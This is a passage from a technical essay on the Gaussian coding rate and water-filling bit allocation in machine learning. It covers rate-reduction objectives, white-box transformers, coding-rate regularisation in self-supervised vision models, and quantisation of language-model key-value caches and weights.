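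Another experiment compares two approximations of the bottleneck on Fashion-MNIST classification. The encoder whose codes are lists of 10 probabilities reached 91.4 per cent accuracy, and one with 16 Gaussian latents reached 90.7 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run. In another experiment with the same settings, the first encoder scored 90.9 per cent, so the difference between the two methods is hardly larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy was 88.7 per cent when the codes had 3 probabilities and 91.2 per cent with 15 or 20. None of the experiments trains a self-supervised encoder or uses SIGReg, so they don't test the claim in the paper's title.

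## Can the Gaussian coding rate serve as a training objective?

The formula ½ log₂ det(I + Σ/θ) gives the rate of an encoder that adds the same noise to every component, which wastes some bits when the source is fixed. Machine-learning researchers use it as a training objective by computing it on a network's features and adjusting the network to increase it. This works well on image benchmarks, mainly because the formula gives higher values when features vary in many directions. The value is often far from the number of bits needed to encode the features.

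### Counting distinguishable points

Ma and colleagues used the coding rate for clustering in 2007, and Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, made it a training objective for deep networks. For m feature vectors with d coordinates each, stored as the columns of a matrix Z, it is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det( I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ ).

If the features have mean zero, ZZᵀ/m is their covariance matrix Σ. The constant ε² is the total squared error allowed per vector, so θ = ε²/d is the error per coordinate, and the formula becomes ½ log₂ det(I + Σ/θ).

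One derivation of the coding rate counts how many small balls fit into the region the features occupy. Suppose noise of variance θ blurs each feature vector in every direction. The blurred features fill an ellipsoid with volume proportional to √det(Σ + θI), and the noise around one vector fills a ball with volume proportional to √det(θI). The ratio of the two volumes is √det(I + Σ/θ), and its logarithm is the coding rate. In the running example at θ = 0.5, the ratio is √(9 × 3 × 1.5) ≈ 6.4, so the coding rate is 2.67 bits.

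This argument relies on packing balls so that a receiver can tell them apart, whereas the rate-distortion function comes from covering the source with balls. In each direction, the packing count uses log₂(1 + λ/θ) and the covering count uses log₂⁺(λ/θ).

| λ/θ | Reverse water-filling (bits) | Coding rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
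| 8 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 3.32 | 3.33 |

The coding rate is always the higher of the two. The difference is largest, at half a bit per direction, when the variance equals the water level, and is close to zero when the variance is far above it.

### The network chooses the spectrum

In compression, the spectrum is given and the goal is to use few bits. In training, the network can change the spectrum of its features, and the objective rewards a higher rate. A VAE's training loss also contains a rate term, but that term penalizes a higher rate.

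This is the problem of dividing power among channels that ordinary water-filling solves, with the variances λ_i as the powers, θ as the noise in every channel and the coding rate as the total capacity. Because the noise is the same in every channel, dividing the total variance equally maximizes the rate. For a total variance of 5.25 at θ = 0.5, the spectrum 4, 1, 0.25 gives a rate of 2.67 bits, while three variances of 1.75 give 3.25 bits, the maximum for three directions.

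The slope of the formula drives the spectrum towards evenness. Adding a little variance to a direction raises the coding rate by 1/(2(λ + θ)) nats per unit of variance. In the example, this is 0.11 for the largest component, 0.33 for the second and 0.67 for the smallest. The reverse water-filling formula would give the smallest component no reward at all, because its variance is below θ and a small increase leaves its rate at zero. The extra fraction of a bit that makes the coding rate inaccurate near the water level is therefore what makes it useful in training. It pushes weak directions to grow. (If a direction has exactly zero variance, the gradient with respect to the features is zero as well, but any small spread grows exponentially at first.)

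The coding rate also rises when the features get longer, so a network could increase it without limit by multiplying its outputs by larger and larger constants. Yu and colleagues prevent this by scaling each feature vector to length 1 or fixing the average squared length within each class.

### Spread the whole, compress each class

A large coding rate alone says nothing about what the features represent. *Maximal coding rate reduction*, the objective that Yu and colleagues propose, adds class labels. If class j contains m_j of the m samples and Z_j holds its features, the network maximises

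ΔR = R(Z) − Σ_j (m_j/m) R(Z_j).

The first term spreads out the features as a whole, and the second compresses each class. The difference is never negative, which *A classification performance evaluation measure considering data separability* (2022) derives from the concavity of the log-determinant. It is zero when all classes have the same distribution and cannot be separated.

Suppose two equally common classes lie along two lines in a plane, with variance 1 along each line, and θ = 0.1. Each class has a coding rate of 1.73 bits. If the lines coincide, the whole set also has a rate of 1.73 bits, so the reduction is zero. If the lines meet at 45 degrees, the reduction is 0.55 bits, and at a right angle it reaches its maximum of 0.86 bits.

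Yu and colleagues prove that the same holds in general. They assume that class j can occupy at most d_j dimensions and that the dimension d of the feature space is at least the sum of the d_j. At the optimum, the classes then lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces. If ε is also small enough that ε⁴ < (m_j/m)(d/d_j)² for every class, each class fills all d_j of its dimensions, with equal variance in all of them except possibly one.

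*Efficient Maximal Coding Rate Reduction by Variational Forms* (Baek, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that driving cross-entropy loss to zero tends to shrink each class to a single point in the last hidden layer, which erases the differences between members of a class. Maximizing rate reduction keeps those differences because spreading a class over more dimensions raises the coding rate of the whole dataset more than it raises the class's own term, which the objective subtracts.

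In the 2020 experiments, Yu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, which they gave 128 output features. They assigned each new image the label of the nearest class subspace. They replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and trained the same network with each loss.

| Share of corrupted labels | Cross-entropy accuracy | Rate reduction accuracy |
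|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.91% | 91.16% |
| 30% | 79.15% | 88.18% |
| 50% | 60.37% | 84.30% |

Rate reduction and cross-entropy perform almost equally when few labels are wrong, but rate reduction does much better when many are. Yu and colleagues leave open why the objective resists label noise. Their comparison uses plain cross-entropy with the same training settings, so it does not show how rate reduction compares with methods designed for noisy labels.

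In the experiments without labels, 50 altered copies of each image formed a separate class. Training directly on ΔR gave features whose clusters matched the true classes for 57 per cent of images, compared with 62 per cent for the best earlier method. The coding rate of the whole set grew quickly and training stalled at a local maximum. Changing the scaling of the first term of ΔR, so that the features first contracted and then expanded, raised the figure to 68 per cent. Features trained with labels reached over 99 per cent on the same measure, so the weakness came from optimising without labels, not from the form of the optimum.

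Computation time was another obstacle. Every class needs its own log-determinant, and the number of operations for each one grows as the cube of the feature dimension or the number of samples, whichever is smaller. Baek and colleagues note that this had confined the method to datasets with few classes. They replace the class terms with sums of log(1 + c·a), where each a measures how much a class uses one direction in a shared dictionary. A penalty keeps these values consistent with the real features. Their version was much faster with many classes, and often more accurate.

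### What gradient ascent finds

The objective is a difference of two concave functions, so it could have many poor local maxima. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, describe all the points where its gradient vanishes. To make the analysis possible, they drop the length constraint and subtract a penalty instead:

F(Z) = ΔR − (w/2)‖Z‖²,

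where ‖Z‖² is the sum of squares of all entries and logarithms are natural. They also treat the features as free variables, as if the network could place every training sample anywhere. The penalty weight w must be positive and at most

(1/(mθ)) · (√(m/m_max) − 1)/(√(m/m_max) + 1),

where m_max is the size of the largest class. Under these conditions, every point with zero gradient is either a local maximum or a *strict saddle*, a point from which some direction curves upwards. Gradient ascent from a random start almost surely avoids strict saddles. At every local maximum, different classes lie in orthogonal subspaces, and each class has equal variance in all the directions it uses.

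Some local maxima are poor representations, however. The theorem allows a class to use any number of dimensions, including none, so setting every feature to zero also gives a local maximum. Near zero, the rate of the whole set and the average class rate grow equally fast and cancel, which leaves only the penalty. A direction therefore grows only if it starts above a threshold, which can be very low. In the main simulation, a direction of the smallest class grows if its singular value (the square root of the summed squares along it) exceeds about 0.07, compared with 2.8 at the optimum.

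When classes differ in size, the global maximum can give a worse representation than a local one. The simulation has 100 feature dimensions and classes of 30, 40, 60 and 70 samples. The global maximum gives the three smaller classes 30, 40 and 30 dimensions and sets all features of the largest class to zero. Gradient ascent found a local maximum that gives every class nonzero features, with 24, 27, 26 and 23 dimensions. Wang and colleagues point out that such local maxima may be preferable in practice.

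They also prove that when the classes are equal in size and ε is small enough, the global solutions of the penalised problem are the same as those of the original, or at least include them. But the bound on ε that guarantees this shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. For 1,000 samples, ten classes and 128 dimensions, it is about 10⁻²⁸, while the CIFAR-10 experiments used an ε of about 0.7. The evidence linking the two problems at realistic settings is therefore experimental. Networks trained on balanced subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 2,500 images, came extremely close to the optimal value of F, and their classes were nearly orthogonal.

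In the 2024 simulations, the error also shrank by a roughly constant factor per step. Wang, Liu and colleagues proved why in *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (October 2026). Close to the set of local maxima, the distance to that set is at most a constant times the size of the gradient, so the gradient cannot become small while the features are still far from the set. Once an algorithm is in this region, it converges at a constant rate if its steps increase F sufficiently. The theorem requires the same limit on w and covers all local maxima, including the undesirable ones.

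This result also treats the features as free variables. It carries over to a network's weights under additional conditions. It is sufficient, for example, that small changes to the weights can move every feature of every training sample independently. This requires at least as many weights as feature coordinates in the whole training set. For CIFAR-10 with 128 features, the minimum is 6.4 million weights, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 256 features, the minimum is about 330 million, far more than the 86 million weights of ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer.

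### Layers as optimisation steps

If gradient ascent on the features leads to a good representation, a network could carry out that ascent itself, one step per layer. ReduNet, which members of the same group designed, does this for rate reduction. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) applies the idea to the transformer, an architecture that represents an image as a set of vectors called tokens, one per patch. The resulting model, CRATE, aims to maximise

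R(Z) − Σ_k R(U_kᵀZ) − (a penalty on the number of nonzero entries).

The columns of Z are now tokens, and each U_k is a learned basis of a low-dimensional subspace. In a standard transformer, an attention layer mixes the tokens and a small network then processes each one separately. The paper derives the attention layer as a step that lowers the second term and replaces the small network with a step that makes the tokens sparse.

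To derive attention, let P = U_kᵀZ be the tokens projected onto one subspace. The gradient of their coding rate is proportional to U_k P(I + γPᵀP)⁻¹, where γ depends on ε and on the numbers of tokens and dimensions. The matrix PᵀP contains the inner products between tokens, which attention uses to determine how much each token draws on the others. Approximating the inverse by I − γPᵀP splits the gradient into two terms, a multiple of U_k P and an attention-like term U_k P(PᵀP). The last step applies a *softmax* to the inner products, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1.

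Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that the conceptual version of CRATE omits the first term and that this reverses the effect of the step. A descent step subtracts the first term, which shrinks the tokens, and adds the second, which enlarges them. With only the second term, and leaving out the softmax, a single number z becomes z plus a positive multiple of z³, so it always moves away from zero. In a test with 12 attention-only layers and random Gaussian tokens, every layer raised the coding rate it was supposed to lower.

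The approximation of the inverse is also limited, because it is accurate only if the eigenvalues of γPᵀP are well below 1, which means that the variances are well below the water level. Reverse water-filling would give no bits to directions with variances this low.

Hu and colleagues found a more favourable result when they measured the whole objective in complete CRATE models. In randomly initialised networks, the objective improved over roughly the first nine layers and worsened in the rest. Training made it worse at almost every layer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and that training restores information needed for the task. The finding weakens the claim that a trained network's layers optimise this objective. Across many model variants, however, the objective predicted generalisation better than several standard measures did, and adding it to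 the loss improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the spreading term R(Z) but moves it from the layers into the training loss, and derives the layers from the other two terms. The resulting network has attention but no separate per-token networks. It reached 88.88 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.18 per cent for CRATE, and used about 31 per cent fewer parameters than CRATE. The step sizes in each layer start at their derived values but change during training, so even here the trained layers need not be exact optimisation steps.

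### Simplifying DINO

The coding rate has had its clearest practical success in self-supervised learning, where it appears without class terms. A network can trivially match the features of two crops of a photograph by giving every image the same features. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves that this constant encoder remains a global optimum even if the network is also trained to predict the features of hidden patches, so something else has to keep the features apart.

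DINO, a widely used method, does this indirectly. A *student* network learns to match a *teacher* network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. An extra layer expands the features to as many as 65,536 outputs, and the method centres the teacher's outputs and turns both sets into probabilities before comparing them. Small changes to the settings can make the features collapse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization*, remove these steps and minimise

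½ E|z_student − z_teacher|² − c · R(Cov z_student),

where the features have length 1 and c sets the strength of the coding-rate term. They call the method SimDINO, and the corresponding version of the later DINOv2 SimDINOv2. The table gives their accuracies on ImageNet after 100 epochs (passes through the training set). The k-NN score classifies an image by its nearest neighbours among the training features, and the linear score comes from a linear classifier on fixed features. ViT-L is a larger network than ViT-B.

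| Method | Network | k-NN (%) | Linear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ViT-B | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| SimDINO | ViT-B | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| DINO | ViT-L | diverged | diverged |
| SimDINO | ViT-L | 75.6 | 77.4 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-B | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| SimDINOv2 | ViT-B | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-L | 80.8 | 82.0 |
| SimDINOv2 | ViT-L | 81.1 | 82.4 |

When Wu and colleagues trained the larger network with the smaller one's settings, DINO diverged but SimDINO trained normally. On ADE20K, which tests labelling every pixel in a scene, SimDINOv2 with ViT-B achieved 36.9 per cent overlap with the correct regions, compared with 32.5 per cent for DINOv2. On DAVIS, which tests whether features can track objects through a video, SimDINO matched DINO at 63.0, but SimDINOv2 scored 60.9 to DINOv2's 53.2.

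These results show that an explicit spread term can replace many components that need careful tuning. They do not isolate the effect of the log-determinant, because the new method also changes the loss and removes the output layer. VICReg, an earlier method that Wu and colleagues describe as similar in spirit, prevents collapse with two simpler penalties, one on coordinates with too little variance and one on correlations between coordinates.

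### Is the covariance enough?

The original argument for the coding rate was that it measures bits. Yu and colleagues chose it because entropy is ill-defined for continuous features confined to a subspace, whereas the coding rate is easy to compute from samples. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook by several of the main researchers behind the approach, presents compression as a universal principle for learning representations.

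At the settings used in practice, the coding rate is a poor estimate of the number of bits needed, even for Gaussian features. With features of length 1 and an even spectrum, each of the d variances is 1/d, so the ratio of variance to water level, λ/θ, is 1/ε². The CIFAR-10 experiments used ε² = 0.5, which gives a ratio of 2. For d = 128, the coding rate is then 101 bits, while reverse water-filling gives 64 bits.

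The error is much larger when the features form classes, as intended. Suppose ten equally common classes each fill 12 dimensions of their own evenly, again with 128 features of length 1 and ε² = 0.5. The coding rate is 98.9 bits for the whole set and 26.9 bits for each class, so the rate reduction is 72 bits. But a code can send the class label in 3.3 bits and then describe the features within the class, using about 30 bits in total. The figure for the whole set is about three times too high because it treats a mixture of ten distributions as one Gaussian. The objective rewards the network for making this single-Gaussian description as long as possible relative to a class-by-class one. That is a sensible way to separate classes, but the 72 bits cannot be the information that the features carry about the label, which is at most 3.3 bits.

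Wu and colleagues make a more modest claim. They call the coding rate an approximation to the Gaussian rate-distortion function that becomes perfect as ε goes to zero, and "a measure of size of the covariance" even for features that are not Gaussian. This defence is sound and is enough to justify using the coding rate in SimDINO. But it removes the main reason for preferring the coding rate to other measures of spread, so the choice between them has to depend on how well they work.

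The main alternative is SIGReg, LeJEPA's test of whether random projections of the features look Gaussian. *LeJEPA* (2025) recommends using the Epps–Pulley test, which compares characteristic functions (the Fourier transforms of distributions). Bai and colleagues prove that, at fixed total variance, the coding rate and the covariance part of SIGReg have the same unique optimum, an even spectrum, and that close to it both penalties grow with the squared distance of Σ from that optimum. SIGReg also penalises skewness and other higher-order departures from a Gaussian, which do not affect the coding rate.

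A covariance matrix can be misleading. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Let a feature x take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. The pair (x, |x|) has uncorrelated coordinates with variances 2/3 and 2/9, so its covariance matrix indicates two directions of variation, although x determines both. The cosine components of the sawbridge are a more extreme example. Scaled to equal variance, 256 of them reach the maximum coding rate for 256 features, yet a single random number determines them all. SIGReg might not help much here, because a random projection of so many uncorrelated cosines is close to Gaussian.

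Demirel and colleagues draw a practical lesson from their example. Self-supervised methods usually apply the spread penalty after a small extra network, the *projection head*, which users discard after training. The head can turn features with few directions of variation into outputs with many, so the penalty may be satisfied while the features that people actually use remain nearly collapsed. Their method, λ-JEPA, therefore applies a penalty both before and after the head:

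½ [ |μ|² + tr Σ − ln det(Σ + δI) − d ],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, averaged over the crops of each image, and δ is a small constant. Up to a constant, the log-determinant term is the coding rate at water level δ with a minus sign, and the trace term, the total variance, prevents the features from growing without limit. With δ = 0, the whole expression is the relative entropy of a Gaussian with this mean and covariance from a standard Gaussian. It ignores everything about the distribution beyond its mean and covariance.

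The table gives results for ViT-B after 100 epochs on ImageNet. The transfer score is the average accuracy of linear classifiers on eight other image datasets. VISReg is another regulariser that controls the shape of the distribution as well as its variance. iBOT extends DINO by also predicting hidden patches.

| Method | ImageNet linear (%) | Transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 69.7 | 74.2 |
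| VISReg | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| DINO | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| λ-JEPA | 74.2 | 80.9 |
| iBOT | 77.0 | 80.7 |

The covariance penalty beats both methods that push features towards a particular distribution. DINO's score differs from the one Wu and colleagues report, so the two tables are not directly comparable. After 400 epochs, λ-JEPA reached 76.0 and 82.0 per cent, slightly behind DINO at 77.2 and 83.1. In the longest video runs, it scored 48.3 per cent against 40.4 for LeVJEPA, the video version of LeJEPA, on a test that depends on the order of events, but 57.1 against 61.0 on still images.

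Much of the advantage may come from the penalty's position in the network. In a controlled experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, Demirel and colleagues added their penalty before the projection head in six existing methods, including LeJEPA and VICReg, and left the original losses unchanged. In all six, the features varied in more directions and both k-NN and linear classifiers became more accurate. LeJEPA improved even though it already had a full Gaussian penalty after the head. The benchmarks show that a covariance penalty can be enough for good features, but matching the rest of the distribution may still help, since nobody has yet compared the log-determinant with SIGReg at the same place in the same network at this scale.

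## Does water-filling help to compress a trained network's activations and weights?

A running language model's weights and many of its activations take up memory, and reading them takes time. Several research groups used reverse water-filling in 2026 to decide how precisely to store each part. The method helps most at one or two bits per number, when the parts differ greatly in importance and the variances measure what matters to the model's output.

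### The key-value cache

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, *attention* computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It multiplies the current token's query by the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and the model reads the whole cache to produce each new token. *SPECTRA* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, can handle 65,000 tokens in 24 GB of memory at 16 bits per number, and 793,000 with a cache 12 times smaller.

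Simple methods store every number in the cache with the same precision, and their accuracy drops sharply at about 2 bits. The keys' coordinates, called *channels*, are correlated, so no channel clearly should get more bits than another. *SPECTRA* finds that after a rotation makes the channels uncorrelated, a quarter of them hold 96 per cent of the keys' energy (the sum of squares). The average channel in that quarter has 72 times the energy of the average channel in the rest, so water-filling would give it about 3 more bits.

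### Measuring the error at the output of attention

Copying the keys more precisely helps only if it makes the output of attention more accurate, so *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) measures distortion at that output. For one query q, the output is o = Σ a_i v_i W, where a_i is the weight on token i, v_i is its value and W is a fixed output matrix.

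An error δk_i in a key changes that token's score by q·δk_i, apart from a constant scale factor. To first order, this moves the output by a_i (q·δk_i)(v_iW − o). An error δv_i in a value moves it by a_i δv_i W. If all these errors are independent and have mean zero, their expected squares add up. With the same expected squared error in channel c for every token, written E(δk_c²) or E(δv_c²), the total is approximately

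D ≈ [Σ_i a_i² |v_iW − o|²] · [Σ_c q_c² E(δk_c²)] + [Σ_i a_i²] · [Σ_c |W_c|² E(δv_c²)],

where W_c is row c of W. In each term, one bracket depends on the tokens and the other on the channels. To divide bits among channels, an encoder only needs the weights q_c² for keys and |W_c|² for values. Key channels that the queries hardly use can be stored coarsely.

Their method, attention-aware transform coding, first removes the correlations. The keys are K = XM, where X contains the inputs to the layer and M is the key matrix. Let Σ = LLᵀ be the Cholesky decomposition of the inputs' second-moment matrix, with L lower triangular. The singular value decomposition LᵀM = USPᵀ then gives two matrices, A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹U√S and B = √S Pᵀ. The cache stores H = XA, and multiplying by B recovers the keys exactly. The stored channels are uncorrelated, but their variances are the singular values s_c and can differ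 widely, so this step is not whitening in the usual sense, although Laus and colleagues call it that.

Next, the method runs the model on 256 calibration texts of 2,048 tokens each, half web pages and half mathematical reasoning. It records the variance σ_c² of each stored channel and a weight w_c. For keys, w_c is the average of (B_c·q)², where B_c is row c of B, and for values it is |B_cW|². It then chooses whole numbers of bits b_c to minimise

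Σ w_c σ_c² 2^(−2b_c),

with one budget for the keys of all layers and another for the values. If fractional bits were allowed, the solution would be b_c = ½ log₂⁺(w_cσ_c²/θ), which is reverse water-filling with weighted variances. If the queries had equal variance in every direction, w_cσ_c² would be proportional to s_c², the variance of the keys along an eigenvector. The attention weights therefore change the allocation for keys only if queries favour some directions over others.

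The last step rounds each channel to an evenly spaced grid. The spacing depends on the channel's range in the calibration texts and on the largest value of the token being stored. The first 4 tokens and the latest 128 stay at full precision.

The table gives scores on LongBench (tasks on long documents), GSM8K (school mathematics), RULER (mostly retrieval from long texts, here 32,000 tokens long) and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. KIVI and KVQuant are earlier quantisers. The variance-only version of the method minimises the error of the keys and values themselves.

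| Method | Reduction | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, LongBench | Qwen-2.5-7B, RULER | Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1× | 0.570 | 0.789 | 0.574 | 0.720 | 0.708 |
| KIVI | 5.00× | 0.564 | 0.730 | 0.351 | 0.233 | 0.166 |
| KVQuant | 5.91× | 0.549 | 0.754 | 0.558 | 0.643 | 0.478 |
| Variance only | 5.82× | 0.566 | 0.780 | 0.558 | 0.690 | 0.674 |
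| Attention-aware | 5.82× | 0.558 | 0.773 | 0.567 | 0.715 | 0.710 |

In all 18 of Laus and colleagues' comparisons, the attention-aware version scored within two standard errors of the uncompressed model, though this does not rule out small losses. At this budget, the attention weights make no clear difference on Llama and a modest one on Qwen. At 2 bits per number, about a sevenfold reduction, the variance-only version's RULER scores fell sharply as the texts grew longer, while the attention-aware version stayed close to the uncompressed model. The distortion formula assumes small errors, so the evidence that it is useful at 2 bits comes from experiments.

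### Channels, tokens or frequencies

*SPECTRA* uses nearly the same transform but divides neighbouring channels into groups and gives every channel in a group the same number of bits. Its allocation rule minimises the error of the stored channels, not of the keys that the model rebuilds from them. If one stored channel has 16 times the variance of another, the rule gives it 2 more bits. The corresponding variances in the keys differ by a factor of 256, which would justify 4 more bits. Even so, at an average of one bit per channel, unequal allocation reduced the error at the output of attention by a median factor of 1.6 across layers, and by up to 5.5.

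*RDKV* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the bits for values among tokens and the bits for keys among channels. A token's weight is the total attention it receives while the model reads the prompt. A key channel's weight is the product of the lengths of its query and key columns. The allowed widths are 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits, and a token with 0 bits is deleted from the cache. The objective adds up root-mean-square errors, which fall as 2^(−b) for a width of b bits, so doubling a weight adds one bit instead of half a bit.

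A third choice is a cosine transform, which *TACT-KV* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses for medical scans. A CT scan becomes a three-dimensional grid of tokens, and neighbouring tokens have similar keys and values. The method applies the transform along all three axes and divides the bits among the resulting spatial frequencies. The transform is fixed, so it needs no calibration data. It works for much the same reason that sine waves are the components of a stationary process.

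| Method | What gets the bits | Widths | Model and test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPECTRA* | Groups of uncorrelated channels | 0 and up | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 LongBench tasks | 51.89 at 8.84× reduction (uncompressed: 53.24) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens for values, channels for keys | 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Llama-3.1-8B, 16 LongBench tasks | 48.73 with 2.48% of the cache (uncompressed: 49.82) |
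| Qu and colleagues | Spatial frequencies | 0 to 8 | MedGemma 1.5 4B, detecting brain haemorrhage | 3.78% of predictions changed at 1 bit |

These results come from different tests and are not a ranking. *SPECTRA* reports the best configuration of every method in each range of compression, with 150 examples per task. Its score of 54.00 at a 7.66-fold reduction is higher than the uncompressed model's, so differences of a point mean little. Two methods that quantise uniformly after a rotation scored clearly lower, at 46 and 47, for an eightfold reduction. On another model, Mistral-7B, *SPECTRA* had no such advantage over the best alternatives. It scored 51.17 at a 7.73-fold reduction, and two other quantisers scored 51.83 and 52.23 at a 7.11-fold reduction.

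Deleting tokens allows much stronger compression, but it requires predicting from the prompt which tokens the model will need later. With a budget equivalent to 1,024 full-precision tokens per layer, Zhang and colleagues' method matched the uncompressed model on RULER texts of 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 67.0, compared with 79.9 for the uncompressed model and 62.9 for the best alternative.

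### When whole bits cancel the gain

D'Alberto, Sirasao and colleagues (2026), in *Ablation, Statistical Inference, and Validation for KV-Cache Compression*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared water-filling with uniform allocation on six kinds of synthetic data. On four of them, the two methods gave identical results at every budget.

The reason is that their encoder assigns whole bits. Suppose two components have variances 4 and 1 and the budget is 4 bits. With 2 bits each, the errors are 4/16 and 1/16, ignoring the quantiser's constant factor. With 3 bits and 1 bit, they are 4/64 and 1/4. Both allocations leave a total error of 0.3125. Moving a whole bit from an equal split therefore reduces the total error only when the variance ratio exceeds 4. Ideal water-filling would use 2.5 and 1.5 bits and reduce the error to 0.25.

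The same holds for any number of components. A greedy encoder assigns bits one at a time, each to the component with the largest remaining error, and each bit divides that component's error by 4. If no variance is more than 4 times another, a component that has just received its first bit has no more error left than any component that has not yet received one. Every component therefore gets its first bit before any gets a second, and the allocation is uniform whenever the budget is a whole number of bits per component. Fractional bits would not help much. The coding gain (the ratio of the variances' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean) is at most 1.26 for such variances, so ideal allocation lowers the error by at most 21 per cent.

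On the steepest synthetic spectrum, which had a variance ratio of 8, water-filling did change the allocation. But the output error changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.41, and water-filling did better at only three of six budgets.

Water-filling could make little difference in this experiment. The encoder first selects a few high-variance directions, typically 8 out of 128, and varies the bit allocation only among those. The other 120 get 2 bits each, regardless of their variance. Most of the inequality in the spectrum is between the two groups, and selecting the directions already accounts for it. Every direction must get at least 2 bits, so at the lowest budget, an average of 2 bits per direction, the allocation has to be uniform.

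Real caches differ from this test in their spectra. In the keys that *SPECTRA* analysed, the top quarter has 72 times the average energy of the rest, far above 4. If each group had a flat spectrum, ideal allocation would divide the error by 6.4 at any budget above about 0.8 bits per channel. Unequal allocation can also give channels no bits, an option that Zhang and colleagues tested in a mixed scheme. With a budget of 512 tokens per layer, their full method scored 49.22 on LongBench. It scored 40.59 without the 0-bit option and 47.18 with only 0 or 16 bits. With three widths (0, 4 and 16) it scored 49.05, so most of the benefit came from having both deletion and some intermediate precision.

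Water-filling's effect on the model's answers also depends on the number of bits. Qu and colleagues prove that, at high rates, water-filling divides the error of uniform allocation by the coding gain, whatever the number of bits, but at higher rates both errors are too small to change many answers. On the haemorrhage test, water-filling changed 3.78 per cent of predictions at 1 bit, compared with 6.27 per cent for the next best method. At 4 bits it changed 1.09 per cent, slightly more than KVQuant's 1.02. The theorem assumes fractional bits and a positive rate for every frequency, and neither assumption holds near 1 bit. In tests at that rate, the predicted gain was within 30 per cent of the measured gain for three of six models.

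Even with a steep spectrum and a low budget, water-filling needs a reliable estimate of the covariance. D'Alberto and colleagues also tested data with heavy tails (Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom), in which a few extreme tokens dominate the calibration sample. The estimated directions were wrong for new tokens, and the error stayed near 0.7 however many bits the encoder used. A random rotation with equal bits, which needs no calibration, had an error of 0.01 or less at 6 bits. They used no data from a real language model, so their tests don't show how often water-filling fails this way in real models.

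### For weights, the activations supply the spectrum

A linear layer multiplies its input activations X by a matrix of weights. Let w be one row of this matrix and ŵ its compressed version, both written as columns. The layer's output changes by (w − ŵ)ᵀX, so the expected squared error is

E[((w − ŵ)ᵀX)²] = (w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ), with Σ = E(XXᵀ).

In coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ, this is Σ_i λ_i e_i², where e_i is the error of the weights along eigenvector i. An error is harmless in a direction where the activations are always zero. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ², we can multiply each rotated weight by √λ_i to get an ordinary Gaussian source with component variances σ²λ_i. Reverse water-filling then gives the lowest possible rate. Because the weights have a flat spectrum, the differences between these variances come entirely from the activations.

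For example, if σ² = 1 and the activations have variances 4, 1 and 0.25, describing a row of three weights with an expected output error of 1.25 takes at least 2 bits in total.

Rotating the weights and filling to a water level is impractical because the decoder would need the eigenvectors to rotate them back. For a layer with n inputs, the eigenvectors contain n² numbers, about as many as the weights themselves. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rotation by giving each column of the weight matrix its own rate.

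They factor Σ as LLᵀ, with L lower triangular, so that the error of a row becomes |(w − ŵ)ᵀL|². The encoder rounds the last column of the weight matrix to a grid with spacing α_n. It then adjusts the targets for the earlier columns to compensate for the rounding error and moves to the column before. When it has finished, coordinate i of the error is nearly uniform over an interval of width α_iℓ_ii, where ℓ_ii is a diagonal entry of L. An entropy coder compresses the grid numbers, and column i takes about h(w_i) − log₂ α_i bits per weight. For a fixed total rate, the error Σ (α_iℓ_ii)²/12 is smallest when all its terms are equal, so

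α_i = c/ℓ_ii.

The square of ℓ_ii is the variance of input i that remains after predicting it linearly from the inputs before it. So if the earlier inputs largely determine input i, it gets a coarse grid and few bits, even when its variance is large.

Suppose the activations have the same covariance as the weather station's instruments, where two thermometers have variance 2.5 each and covariance 1.5, and an independent instrument has variance 0.25. The values of ℓ_ii² are then 2.5, 1.6 and 0.25, so the second column gets 0.32 bits per weight fewer than the first, and the third gets 1.34 fewer than the second. The product of these values is 1, the same as the product of the component variances 4, 1 and 0.25. At high rates, the lowest possible rate depends only on this product, so giving each column its own rate can match that minimum without a rotation.

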